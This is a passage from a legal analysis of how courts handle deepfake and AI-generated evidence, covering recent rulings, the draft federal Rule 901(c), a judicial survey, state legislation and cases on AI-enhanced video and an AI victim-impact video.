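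Troutman's practical objection was that the approved witnesses are seldom available in such cases. A man who filmed himself abusing a child won't testify that the video is real, and the child shouldn't have to watch it and vouch for it. That leaves expert testimony, but she doubted that there were enough deepfake experts for every case, or that child protection agencies could pay them.

Judge Madeline Singas reasoned that the forger would have had to create several convincing videos with the right faces and voices, and show in them objects that police later found in a locked bedroom with no camera. In one video the daughter rubs her arm and the boyfriend asks about a "shot", and the county proved that she had received vaccinations shortly before the date on the recording. Singas cited research showing that generators in 2022 could produce only short, low-quality video. She accused the majority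 of making a party offering a recording disprove an unsupported theory before a judge may admit it.

The majority answered that tools for making realistic altered videos were widely available by 2022. Both sides were partly right, since people could already swap a face into real footage but couldn't invent a long, convincing scene. Singas's facts vary in strength. The exchange about the vaccination could have come from genuine footage that a forger altered, so it is better evidence of the date than of the abuse. The objects from the bedroom are harder to explain as forgery, because the hacker had no camera there. The majority does not say how a forger would have known about them.

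The court therefore probably rejected genuine videos. The county could have prevented this fairly easily. Police had seized the boyfriend's cameras and computers, but the county offered no evidence from them. A forensic examiner could have recorded test footage on the same camera and compared it with the clips. Even a few more questions to the FBI agent, whose work included digital forensics, might have been enough. The court's decision to dismiss the case instead of sending it back for a better hearing is harder to justify than its rejection of the videos.

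In the column *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*, retired judge Dollinger (2026) writes that the court appears to have made a new rule for video, but the majority says it only applied *Patterson*. Either way, the decision will make little difference to a homeowner with a doorbell camera, because she maintains the equipment and can testify about it. It matters much more when a recording comes from a hacker, an anonymous sender or a hostile owner.

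### The sleeping victim in Iowa

*State v. Amyda* also involved a video that nobody could trace to its source. A woman received a recording of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police couldn't find the device that recorded the video or work out the file's history. A jury convicted the defendant of third-degree sexual abuse.

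On appeal he argued that nobody who had witnessed the abuse, or who knew how the video was made, had testified. He also objected that the video was only a copy of a doubtful original, and his lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes. The Iowa Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 9 October 2026 (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The woman's testimony was enough to support a finding that the video showed what the prosecution said it did. The existence of deepfakes did not raise a genuine question about this video, and the defence had offered no evidence of manipulation.

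| | *Matter of M.S.* (New York) | *State v. Amyda* (Iowa) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Child protection, civil | Criminal |
| Where the video came from | A hacker's computer, about two and a half years after the time stamps | Someone sent it to the woman it shows |
| Who linked it to real people and places | An investigator, and the mother's identifications to police | The woman herself, in court |
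| What was missing | Any witness who had made the recording or examined it for tampering | The device and the file's history |
| Evidence of forgery | None | None |
| Ruling | Excluded, case dismissed | Admitted, conviction upheld |

The Iowa prosecution had a better witness, who could describe the room and the clothing from her own knowledge and answer questions in court. But she had been asleep, so she couldn't say from memory that the events took place, which the New York majority considered the most important point. A forger with photographs of her bedroom and the defendant could also have copied the details she recognised. A New York judge who followed *M.S.* closely might have excluded the video, though the three dissenters would probably have admitted it.

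Iowa's rule is better when the opponent offers nothing specific, because otherwise an opponent could keep out almost any untraceable recording by mentioning AI. The rule is less satisfactory when the opponent has evidence of forgery, because testimony like the woman's would still be enough to admit the video. Capra makes this point about the intermediate appeals court's earlier ruling. The defendant in *Amyda* could still tell the jury that the video was fake, and he did so without any evidence, but the jury convicted him.

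### Accusations with little or nothing behind them

Other courts have spent varying amounts of effort on similar accusations. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a federal case in Nevada, a man sued a casino after a scuffle with its security staff. He said someone had used deepfake technology to insert words he never spoke into police body-camera video and the casino's surveillance footage. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage, which he said couldn't occur naturally.

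He raised this in a motion about spoliation, which means destroying or altering evidence, so he had to prove the alteration by a preponderance of the evidence. The police department's systems administrator declared that the department couldn't add sound or video to its recordings. A forensic analyst for the casino's owner reported that the files were authentic. The judge watched the footage, found no sign of alteration and rejected the claim. A jolt can be a fair reason to ask questions. Both statements came from the other side, but the plaintiff had no answer to either. Capra remarks on how much work it took to reject such a weak accusation.

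In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia about a settlement agreement, the plaintiff said the voice in a recorded phone call was the defendant's, and the defendant said it was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it.

Capra is right that a witness recognising the voice was too little evidence, because an honest witness would also have mistaken a good clone for the real voice. Phone company records, or the original recording on the device that made it, would have been more useful if they still existed. The ruling may well have been correct, even though the witness's testimony doesn't show that.

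The defendant in *United States v. Martinez*, a federal prosecution in California, wanted to inspect the equipment that had captured the government's wiretaps. He said some of the recordings were altered or made by AI, and that the inspection would prove it. The judge refused because the government could authenticate the recordings by showing that its wiretap system produced accurate results, and because the defendant could still make his argument to the jury.

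Capra dislikes this outcome because he wants to keep bare accusations of forgery away from jurors. The defendant's problem was that courts expect an accuser to produce evidence, and the best evidence of tampering may be in equipment that the other side controls. A court that demands a basis for the accusation but refuses all access to the source could reject a true claim for lack of proof. Judges can't let every defendant take apart police equipment on a hunch, but they could order a neutral examiner to compare the recording used in court with the original capture.

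In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia*, a man claimed that the state had convicted him with body-camera footage manipulated by generative AI. A federal judge decided the lawsuit without testing the footage, finding that the man had brought some claims too late and should have brought others as habeas corpus petitions, the usual way to challenge a conviction in federal court.

Ontario's courts have heard the argument too, in cases such as *R. v. Medow*, and the Canadian Judicial Council's guidance cites a ruling that rejected it for lack of support. Large companies have also tried it. In *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested in 2023 that recordings of Elon Musk talking about the company's driver-assistance system might be deepfakes. The judge was unimpressed and ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath. Questioning under oath is a quick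 way to settle such a dispute when the person in the recording is alive and a party to the case.

### When prosecutors must prove that a recording is synthetic

When the alleged crime is making a deepfake, the prosecutor must convince jurors beyond a reasonable doubt that the recording is fake, whereas someone offering an ordinary recording as evidence needs only to show that a reasonable juror could believe it is authentic. A detector's score of "86% fake" wouldn't by itself be enough for a conviction, even if it did mean an 86% chance that the recording was fake.

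New Hampshire's law, which took effect at the start of 2025, makes it a felony to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person for a harmful purpose, such as embarrassing, harassing, entrapping or defaming that person. If the deepfake leads to the person's arrest, that is a separate felony, and the offender must also pay the person's legal costs.

The first defendant was Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old known on social media for motorcycle stunts. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that prosecutors accused him of creating and distributing a fake audio likeness of a local police officer in February 2025, about six weeks after the law took effect. He pleaded not guilty to two felony counts. Martin's *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges* reported his acquittal in September 2026.

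A jury gives no reasons for a verdict of not guilty, so the verdict alone doesn't show which part of the prosecution's case failed. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, treats Cole's acquittal as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content came from AI. That difficulty may explain the verdict, but the prosecution also had to prove that Cole acted knowingly and for a purpose the law covers. A juror who was certain that the audio was synthetic would still have had to acquit if either point was in reasonable doubt.

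An earlier New Hampshire trial shows that proof of AI origin doesn't guarantee a conviction. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging calls to thousands of voters in January 2024 that used an AI-generated voice resembling President Biden's. A jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer faced different charges from Cole under different laws, so his acquittal doesn't explain Cole's, but it suggests that a jury may acquit in a deepfake case without doubting that the recording was fake.

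Prosecutors in such a case have some advantages over a litigant who receives an anonymous clip. The person whose voice or face was copied can testify that they never said the words. If the deepfake is based on a real encounter, jurors may be able to compare it with an original recording, such as an officer's body-camera footage. The defendant's phone or computer may also hold the generator's output or the prompt that produced it, though police need a warrant and must find the right device.

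### What reported cases leave out

Reported rulings cover only disputes that lasted long enough for a judge to write about them. They omit fakes that nobody detected. When an opponent does detect one, the forger may withdraw the exhibit or settle quickly, often confidentially. Many trial judges also rule on objections aloud, without writing anything that a legal database would collect.

Published decisions don't show how many deepfakes courts miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that parties offer 100 deepfakes as evidence in a year and their opponents fail to notice 80. Of the other 20, 15 never reach a written opinion because the case settles or the party withdraws the exhibit. Judges write opinions about the remaining five, which are all crude, and exclude every one. A lawyer who searched the published decisions would conclude that courts had caught every fake. Nobody knows the real figures,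 but the published record would look much the same whether 0 or 800 fakes had gone undetected.

The cases are also a poor guide to how often a false accusation of fakery succeeds. Most of the accusations that reached a ruling failed, which is some evidence of how judges treat them but little evidence of how they affect negotiations. A tenant with a genuine recording of her landlord might accept a smaller settlement because the landlord's lawyer threatens to call an expert and she can't afford one of her own. No court would hear the accusation, so her loss to the liar's dividend would not appear in the cases.

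Even when courts rule, their rulings may not establish what happened. The judge in *Burnley* found the phone recording authentic on evidence that a clone could also have produced, and the majority in *M.S.* expressly declined to say whether the videos were false. Surveys of judges, such as the one by the Federal Judicial Center attached to Capra's memo, can uncover disputes that never led to a written opinion.

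## Should an allegation of fakery change the burden of proof?

The New York majority in *Matter of M.S.* demanded more proof from the party offering the videos, although nobody had produced evidence of forgery. The Iowa court in *State v. Amyda* required no extra proof. A draft federal rule falls between the two. It would require the party offering a recording to convince the judge that it is probably real, but only if evidence supported the allegation of fakery.

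The federal advisory committee on evidence rules took up the problem in 2023 and has a draft rule, Rule 901(c). Judge Singas cited the draft in her *M.S.* dissent as the sensible approach.

### How draft Rule 901(c) works

Suppose a warehouse worker sues her former employer in federal court, claiming it fired her because she was pregnant. She offers a forty-second phone video in which her supervisor gives that reason. The supervisor says the conversation never happened and the video is a deepfake.

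Today the worker can authenticate the video by testifying that she propped her phone on a shelf and recorded the meeting. Suppose the company then calls a forensic examiner, and the judge decides there is a 40% chance that the video is genuine. The judge may still have to admit it, because Rule 901(a) requires only that a reasonable juror could believe the worker.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules set out the current draft in its May 2026 report. In the first step, the company must present evidence sufficient to support a finding that someone used generative AI to fabricate all or part of the video. This is the same low standard that the worker has to meet today. Badge records that place the supervisor at another site that afternoon, together with the examiner's report that his lips don't match the words, would probably meet it.

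In the second step, the worker must show the judge that the video is more likely than not authentic. The judge now weighs the evidence herself, and if she puts the chance that the video is authentic at 40%, she excludes it.

| Judge's estimate that the video is genuine | What the company offers | Today | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Only the claim that it is a deepfake | Admitted | Admitted |
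| 40% | Badge records and an examiner's report | Admitted | Excluded |
| 70% | Badge records and an examiner's report | Admitted | Admitted |

A judge's own doubts don't trigger the draft rule, so it has no procedure for cases like *Mendones* (first row), where the judge noticed the fakes herself. In the third row, the company can still argue to the jury that the video is fake.

The committee's note adds that once the opponent has met the first step, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. That reasoning fits a colleague who recognises the supervisor's voice, but it fits the worker less well, because she says she made the recording and so is either telling the truth or lying. A judge who believed her could still find the video authentic.

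Whether excluding videos reduces mistakes depends on how accurately juries judge them. Suppose there are 100 videos, each with a 40% chance of being genuine. If judges exclude them all, they wrongly exclude about 40 genuine videos. If judges admit them all and juries are right about 52% of them, which is close to laboratory results for unaided viewers, juries make 48 mistakes. If juries are right about 75%, they make only 25. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the draft rule helps when juries are right less than 60% of the time and does harm when they are right more often. Jurors at a trial also hear about the badge records, so they should do better than people who only watch clips, but nobody has measured how much better.

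The draft requires a party who plans to present evidence of fabrication to give the other side reasonable notice before trial. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, considered a fixed deadline of about 30 days but thought exceptions would become the norm, because signs of a deepfake could turn up at any time. The court can excuse late notice, for instance when someone first produces a video during the trial to contradict a witness. The rule would also cover recordings authenticated under Rule 902 by a certificate instead of a witness.

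The rule covers only fakes made with generative AI. When a member of the parent committee asked why, Capra cited a report by the law professor Rebecca Delfino, which warned that a rule on all "artificial intelligence" would invite challenges to security footage that someone had merely sharpened. Capra accepts that the narrower wording may miss some fakes, but expects ordinary tools to catch those more easily. In the example, the badge records suggest that the video is false but don't show how it was made. A strict judge could hold that the company had not met the first step, although most would probably infer AI, since few people could fake such a video any other way.

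### A sworn denial

The hardest question in the draft may be whether the supervisor's own sworn denial is enough to meet the first step. The judge does not weigh credibility at that step, and a juror who believed the supervisor when he said "I never had this conversation" would have to conclude that the video was fake. Under the committee's note, "a broad claim of 'deepfake'" is not enough, but a sworn denial by the person on the screen is more specific.

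If a sworn denial is enough, anyone caught on a genuine recording can make it harder to admit by lying under oath. If it isn't, an innocent person with no alibi and no money for an examiner can't use the rule. Judge Erica Yew of the Santa Clara County Superior Court has worried that deepfakes may shift the burden of proof without anyone deciding that they should, and asked: "are we now having to prove the negative?" The draft would require the person depicted to produce some evidence that the recording is fake, and then require the other side to prove that it is genuine.

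As a middle position, a judge could accept only denials that include details someone can check, such as where the supervisor was that afternoon. The draft permits this reading but doesn't require it.

The draft deals with the liar's dividend mainly through the first step, which keeps a bare accusation from adding to the proponent's burden. According to the note, the rule doesn't directly address the wider danger that jurors will stop trusting recordings altogether. For that danger, the note relies on Rule 403, which already lets judges exclude confusing evidence, and on judges' power to stop lawyers from making arguments that have no basis in the evidence. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York threw out a judgment for the defendant because the defense lawyer had suggested, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

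These powers depend on a judge who is willing to use them. The text of the draft doesn't stop a party who has failed the first step from telling the jury that the video is fake, as the defendant in *Amyda* did. And a judge can't easily stop a supervisor from testifying that he was never there.

### Grimm and Grossman's proposal, and Delfino's

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who teaches at Duke, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, proposed the first version of Rule 901(c) that the committee debated at length. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reported on that debate in 2024, and EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* treats their proposal as the main one of several.

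Under Grimm and Grossman's April 2024 version, the opponent had to show that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The proponent could still get it admitted by showing that its probative value (its power to prove something) outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. Oddly, a judge who had just found that a video was probably fake could then admit it. Grimm and Grossman later lowered the opponent's burden to showing that a jury could reasonably find the item fabricated or altered, which is close to the committee's first step.

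The remaining difference is in the second step. Under their test, the judge in the warehouse case might admit the video at a 40% chance of being genuine because it is the most important evidence, or exclude it at 60% because a fake would ruin the company's defence. The committee's draft doesn't let judges weigh the stakes this way. But a video's probative value depends on whether it is genuine, so the judge would still have to estimate that, and would have no fixed threshold for admitting the video. Two judges who agreed on the odds could therefore reach opposite rulings. The committee's preponderance test is easier to apply and to review on appeal.

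Delfino's 2023 article *Deepfakes on Trial* went further, proposing that the judge alone decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic and then instruct the jury to accept that decision. A judge who thought the video 40% likely to be authentic would exclude it. At 70% she would admit it, and the company could not argue to the jury that it was fake.

This proposal would do more than any other to reduce the liar's dividend, because lawyers could not suggest in closing arguments that a recording might be a deepfake. It would also spare jurors a dispute between experts that might leave them distrusting all the evidence. But nobody would correct the judge's mistakes. In a criminal trial, a defendant could go to prison because of a video that jurors were forbidden to doubt, and the rule would probably face a constitutional challenge over the right to a jury. The committee's draft gives both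 the judge and the jury a chance to catch a fake.

### What 931 federal judges reported

The committee did not know how often courts faced the problem, so it asked judges. In November 2025 it discussed surveying them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025). In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, sent the survey to all district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to two specialised courts. The results are in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for its May meeting.

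In the survey, 931 judges replied, 45% of those who received it. Only 15 said that a party had challenged a recording or photograph in one of their cases as a deepfake. Ten of them had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Of the 13 district and magistrate judges among the 15, nine had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

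The judges disagreed about whether to change the rules:

| | Amend the rules | Don't amend | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had met a deepfake challenge | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Had not met one | 487 | 402 | 55% |

Judges who have dealt with the problem may have found the existing rules good enough. But the group is very small, so the gap could also be due to chance. If 55% of judges favoured an amendment, a random sample of 15 would include five or fewer supporters about 8% of the time.

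The 15 judges' experience was also more limited than it sounds. The researchers could trace only four of the cases. In one, the expert report supporting the challenge came too late, so the court never reached the merits. Another concerned a zoomed-in clip, which isn't a deepfake. In *Hernandez*, the informant's false recordings came to light only at his sentencing, long after the case against the innocent person had ended. The fourth case's docket contained no dispute about evidence. None of the four shows how existing rules work when a fake is convincing and the opponent can prove it is fake.

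The survey also asked judges whether they would require the challenger to show something first. Among those who had faced a challenge, or had skipped the question of whether they had, eight had required a showing and nine had not. Among the rest, 82% said they would require one. The researchers classified 42% of the 679 descriptions of that showing as involving minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% as involving only a reasoned argument. More than a third would therefore open an inquiry on less than the draft demands, and many others might accept an affidavit from the supervisor. Twenty-six judges (4%) would instead have asked the proponent for more information, which is closer to New York's approach.

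The survey counted only accusations of fakery, so it missed every deepfake that nobody challenged. It also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse. "The judge will sign that restraining order," he said. Courts often issue such orders at first without hearing the other side. Draft Rule 901(c) wouldn't help there, because no opponent would be present to challenge the recording.

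### Acting now or waiting

Capra's main argument for a change is that the existing threshold is too low when an opponent brings real evidence of forgery, because the proponent can still meet it with the testimony it has already offered. He also thinks judges, who see many cases, will recognise fakes better than jurors.

That last claim is doubtful. Judges seldom find out whether they were right, and legal training gave no advantage in the study that Legal Theory Blog summarised. A judge's real advantage is that she can order the company to produce its badge records and the worker to hand over her phone, months before a jury sits.

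The committee's notes are inconsistent about jurors. In its note to draft Rule 901(c), the committee justifies the higher standard by saying that deepfakes have become harder for jurors to detect. For recordings, the evidence supports that view better than the "little to no risk" in its Rule 104 note.

Rulemaking is also slow. Capra calculated that if the committee approved the draft for comment in May 2026, the rule could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. The committee didn't approve it then, so the earliest date on the same schedule is now December 2029. Congress could move faster by writing a rule itself, as it did in 1994 with the rules on evidence of earlier sexual offences, but it rarely does.

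Five of the public comments on a different AI proposal also called for the committee to write a deepfake rule. One came from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. It gave the example of someone altering surveillance footage to put an innocent person at a crime scene. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured exploring a standard like the committee's. Mitchell, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, found few cases but "staggeringly inconsistent results", and noted that Rebecca Wexler, a Berkeley professor who once criticised an amendment aimed at generative AI, now supports a change. ACEDS's *A Judge Just Called for 10 New Rules on AI Evidence* contains another call for new rules and describes Chief Magistrate Judge William Matthewman's account of AI evidence already reaching courts.

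The committee nevertheless decided in May that an amendment was not warranted "at least for now", citing the small number of cases and the survey. Jonathan Mayer, the Justice Department's chief AI officer under President Biden, told NBC News that his team had generally found existing law sufficient, though he warned that this could change quickly. The Canadian guidance that Lee describes also adds no new rule.

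A stronger argument for waiting than the shortage of cases is that a formal procedure may encourage challenges to genuine recordings. Once a "Rule 901(c) notice" is a standard filing, a company with a large legal budget could send one whenever an employee produces a recording, and the employee would have to prepare for a hearing on a genuine video. At present, the company must first persuade a judge to take its suspicion seriously. A rule that protected courts from a few fakes could cause many honest people to lose their evidence, particularly if judges accept a sworn denial without supporting evidence.

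The committee's compromise is to polish the draft and hold it until it is needed, so that it can move "without delay". But this saves only the drafting time. On Capra's figures, public comment and the later approvals would still take more than two and a half years. He suggested publishing the draft and withdrawing it if the cases never came. That seems the stronger plan, because publication would not commit the committee to adopting the draft, and the comments would probably show whether lawyers expect to misuse the first step.

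### Would jurors adjust by themselves?

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks deepfakes require no new rule. In an essay that Capra reproduced for the committee, he argues that if anyone can now make a passable forgery, jurors will learn that fakes are common and trust videos less. A video will then be about as credible as the person who vouches for it, and juries have always had to decide whether to believe witnesses.

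Cheng admits that jurors will make mistakes in the meantime, but he points out that they also overrate eyewitness identifications and their own ability to spot a liar. Courts, he says, generally handle those problems with cross-examination, experts and occasional jury instructions, without special rules of evidence.

Capra makes three objections to the argument. Jurors could be fooled for a long time before they adjusted, and the draft would protect parties during that time. Once jurors had adjusted, they would be equally suspicious of real and fake videos, and he asks why courts should stop distinguishing between the two. He also calls the argument nihilistic, because lawyers could routinely tell juries that no recording can be believed.

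The second objection is a little unfair, since Cheng expects jurors to distinguish between recordings by looking at who presents them. But recordings are most valuable when the witnesses can't settle the question. The worker says the supervisor gave pregnancy as the reason, and the supervisor denies it. If a jury trusts the video only as far as it trusts her, the video adds nothing. A victim who was asleep, as in *Amyda*, may have no way to show what happened except a recording.

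It is also unclear whether people adjust in the right direction, since the loss of confidence in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's study bore little relation to people's errors. The comparison with eyewitnesses partly favours a rule. In *State v. Henderson* (2011), New Jersey's highest court decided that its ordinary test for identifications had not worked. It allowed defendants who showed some evidence of suggestive police procedures to get a pretrial hearing, where the state would have to offer proof that the identification was reliable. That two-step structure is close to draft Rule 901(c), though New Jersey left the final burden on the defendant.

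Cheng's strongest point is that a rule can't create information. If nobody can tell whether the warehouse video is real, a burden of proof only decides who loses. Under the draft, the worker would lose, while existing law lets her take the question to a jury, which might decide in her favor.

### Who pays for the expert

UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* identifies the cost of verifying evidence as a problem under the current rules, and the draft would shift some of that cost from the company to the worker. Now, the company hires an examiner if it wants to attack the video, and the worker can respond with her own testimony. Under the draft, the company might need only an affidavit for the first step. The worker would then need more than her own word, which often means hiring an examiner.

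Suppose, using invented figures, that an examination of her phone costs $10,000 and the video raises her chance of winning from 20% to 50%. In a case worth $40,000, the video is worth $12,000 to her, so she would pay for the examination. In a case worth $25,000, it is worth only $7,500, and she would do better to drop the recording even though it is genuine. In the United States, each side normally pays its own expert's fees even if it wins.

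Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. In a civil case the judge divides the fee between the parties and could order the company to pay most of it. In a criminal case the fee comes from public funds. Federal courts can also fund experts for defendants who can't afford them. Using these powers when an opponent has met the first step would remove much of the unfairness, but the draft doesn't mention costs.

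In England, a party can serve a notice requiring proof of a document without any evidence of forgery, so a bare challenge is easier to make than under the American draft. But the loser of an English civil case usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, so a company that forced a worker to prove an obviously genuine video would expect to pay for that proof. An American rule could similarly make an opponent who loses at the second step pay for the proponent's examiner. This would deter rich parties from bluffing, but it might also discourage an honest person of modest means who had been deepfaked from challenging the recording.

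### The October meeting and the states

The committee planned to test the draft on technologists and lawyers in the autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, sent topics for the symposium. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes its purpose as deciding whether the draft is necessary and, if so, how to keep it workable as technology changes.

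The committee met in Boston on 15 October, the date given in PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. The next day, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could pose a challenge for American courts. That is a notable admission from companies that make generators, but it doesn't help much with the choice of rule. If nobody can spot a fake, an honest opponent will find the first step harder and an honest proponent will find the second harder.

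The meeting does not seem to have moved the draft any closer to publication. By November, Law360 described the project as stuck on the burden for litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI. The parent committee, which would have to approve publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. Individual federal courts may not adopt their own rules in the meantime. Baker Botts, a law firm, wrote in 2026 that the Eastern District of Virginia was unlikely to adopt uniform AI rules before the national judiciary did, and advised lawyers to raise AI evidence problems early in each case.

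Louisiana, the first state to act, chose to regulate lawyers. Its Act 250, in force since August 2025, requires attorneys in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. Attorneys can face contempt and professional discipline if they offer evidence they knew, or should have known, was false or artificially manipulated without disclosing this.

Act 250 makes lawyers responsible for checking evidence, since they are best placed to ask their clients for the original phone. It applies before anyone makes an accusation, so it could stop some fakes that an opponent would never notice. But it does not change the threshold for admission, and a lawyer who asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies has probably complied. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* had no lawyer, so a similar law would not have applied to them.

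In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 11, which would have told the state's Judicial Council to review AI's effect on evidence and write any rules that courts needed, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A New York Assembly bill, introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would admit evidence created by AI only if independent evidence supported it and the proponent showed that the system was reliable. That works when a party admits using AI, but a party who passes off a deepfake as genuine will say that the bill doesn't apply, and the court must still decide whether the recording is fake. Two relevant Utah rules, 707 and 901, were in draft in January 2025, according to a status list from the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025). Texas has also been working on the subject.

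New York already has the strictest approach of these states, because *M.S.* binds its trial judges.

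## When can openly AI-made material be used in court?

Sometimes a party tells the court that AI made or changed an exhibit, such as a sharpened copy of a blurred video or a printout from a deepfake detector. Authentication is then easy, because the exhibit is what the party says it is. It is harder to decide whether the AI's work is accurate enough to rely on. Courts in Washington state and Arizona have rejected material in which software or a relative supplied something that no camera recorded. No federal rule yet specifically covers AI output that a party offers without an expert.

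### Sharpening a video or inventing detail

Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges in Washington over a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone, and the court had already admitted that video, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The footage was blurry, so the defence also wanted to show a version its expert had processed. The expert used Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

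An analyst can enlarge a picture without adding anything to it. Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka* describes testimony that "nearest neighbor" is the most accurate method for examining small objects. Enlarging a picture to four times its width and height this way turns each pixel into a block of sixteen identical ones. The result looks crude but contains only what the phone recorded. Other standard methods blend adjacent pixels by a fixed formula, so a second analyst can repeat the calculation.

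An AI program fills those sixteen pixels with plausible detail. Suppose one grey pixel in the recording covers a patch of the scene made up of eight black squares and eight white ones. Those squares can be arranged in 12,870 ways, all of which average to the same grey. Neighbouring pixels and other frames narrow the choice, but the result is still partly a guess based on the videos in the program's training data. The program could turn a dark smudge in a man's hand into a gun or a phone.

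Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. He applied the *Frye* test, which asks whether the relevant experts generally accept a method. Film-makers widely use Topaz, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that the judge looked to forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. Invented texture that looks good can be acceptable in a film but not in forensic analysis. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, McCullough wrote that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He also feared a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

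The ruling probably did Puloka little harm, because jurors could still watch the original. It also does not rule out video enhanced by a better-tested program. An expert could test a program by blurring sharp footage to the quality of the bystander's video, running the program on it and counting how often a phone comes out as a gun.

It is not always clear whether processing has clarified a recording or invented part of it. Brightening or slowing a video adds nothing to the scene, and combining several frames can bring out detail that the camera recorded. But phones process ordinary photos heavily, so even an "original" may contain detail that software inferred. A judge can at least ask the party to show the original beside the processed copy and call a witness who can explain each step.

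Reconstructions raise the same problem. Since December 2024, federal Rule 107 has let lawyers show an illustrative aid, such as an expert's animation of a crash, unless the risk of misleading jurors substantially outweighs its usefulness. The aid isn't evidence, and jurors don't normally take it into their deliberations. A realistic AI film made from a witness's description is riskier than a plain animation. The generator has to fill in the driver's expression, the lighting and the cars' speed, even if the witness mentioned none of them, and jurors may remember those details as facts.

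### A dead man's forgiveness

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury rejected his claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the judge and expressed forgiveness for his killer, in a script she had written. The likeness said at the start that it was AI, and the video also included real footage of Pelkey.

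At an Arizona manslaughter sentencing, Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI" about an AI video of the victim and called the forgiveness it expressed genuine. He imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, but ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* relayed a television station's report that the sentence was one year longer than prosecutors had requested.

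Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the video carried undue emotional weight. His lawyers hadn't objected at the hearing, so he had to meet the demanding standard of fundamental error. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the victims replied that the video was clearly credited to Pelkey's sister and was no different from others that families show at sentencing. The state added that it matched a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court.

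On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and vacated the sentence. The judges compared the video with photographs in an earlier case, *State v. Rose*, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. The photographs came close to the limit of what is permissible, but they recorded a real event. The AI video presented "the imaginings of the victim's sister" as the victim's own thoughts. It also contained the claim that it was a true representation of Pelkey, and the court held that "no disclaimer could cure that error". The real footage was permissible. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, calls the AI video's flaw an attribution problem, which seems the best reading because the court objected to presenting the sister's words as her brother's.

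The finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is less secure. The figure on screen offered forgiveness, and Judge Lang then gave a longer sentence than the prosecutors wanted. The court conceded that the record doesn't show precisely how the video affected the sentence. The video may have made Pelkey seem more sympathetic and his death seem worse. Wales said that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt in the opinion refers to it several times. Either way, Lang treated the forgiveness as a fact about Pelkey, who never expressed it in those words.

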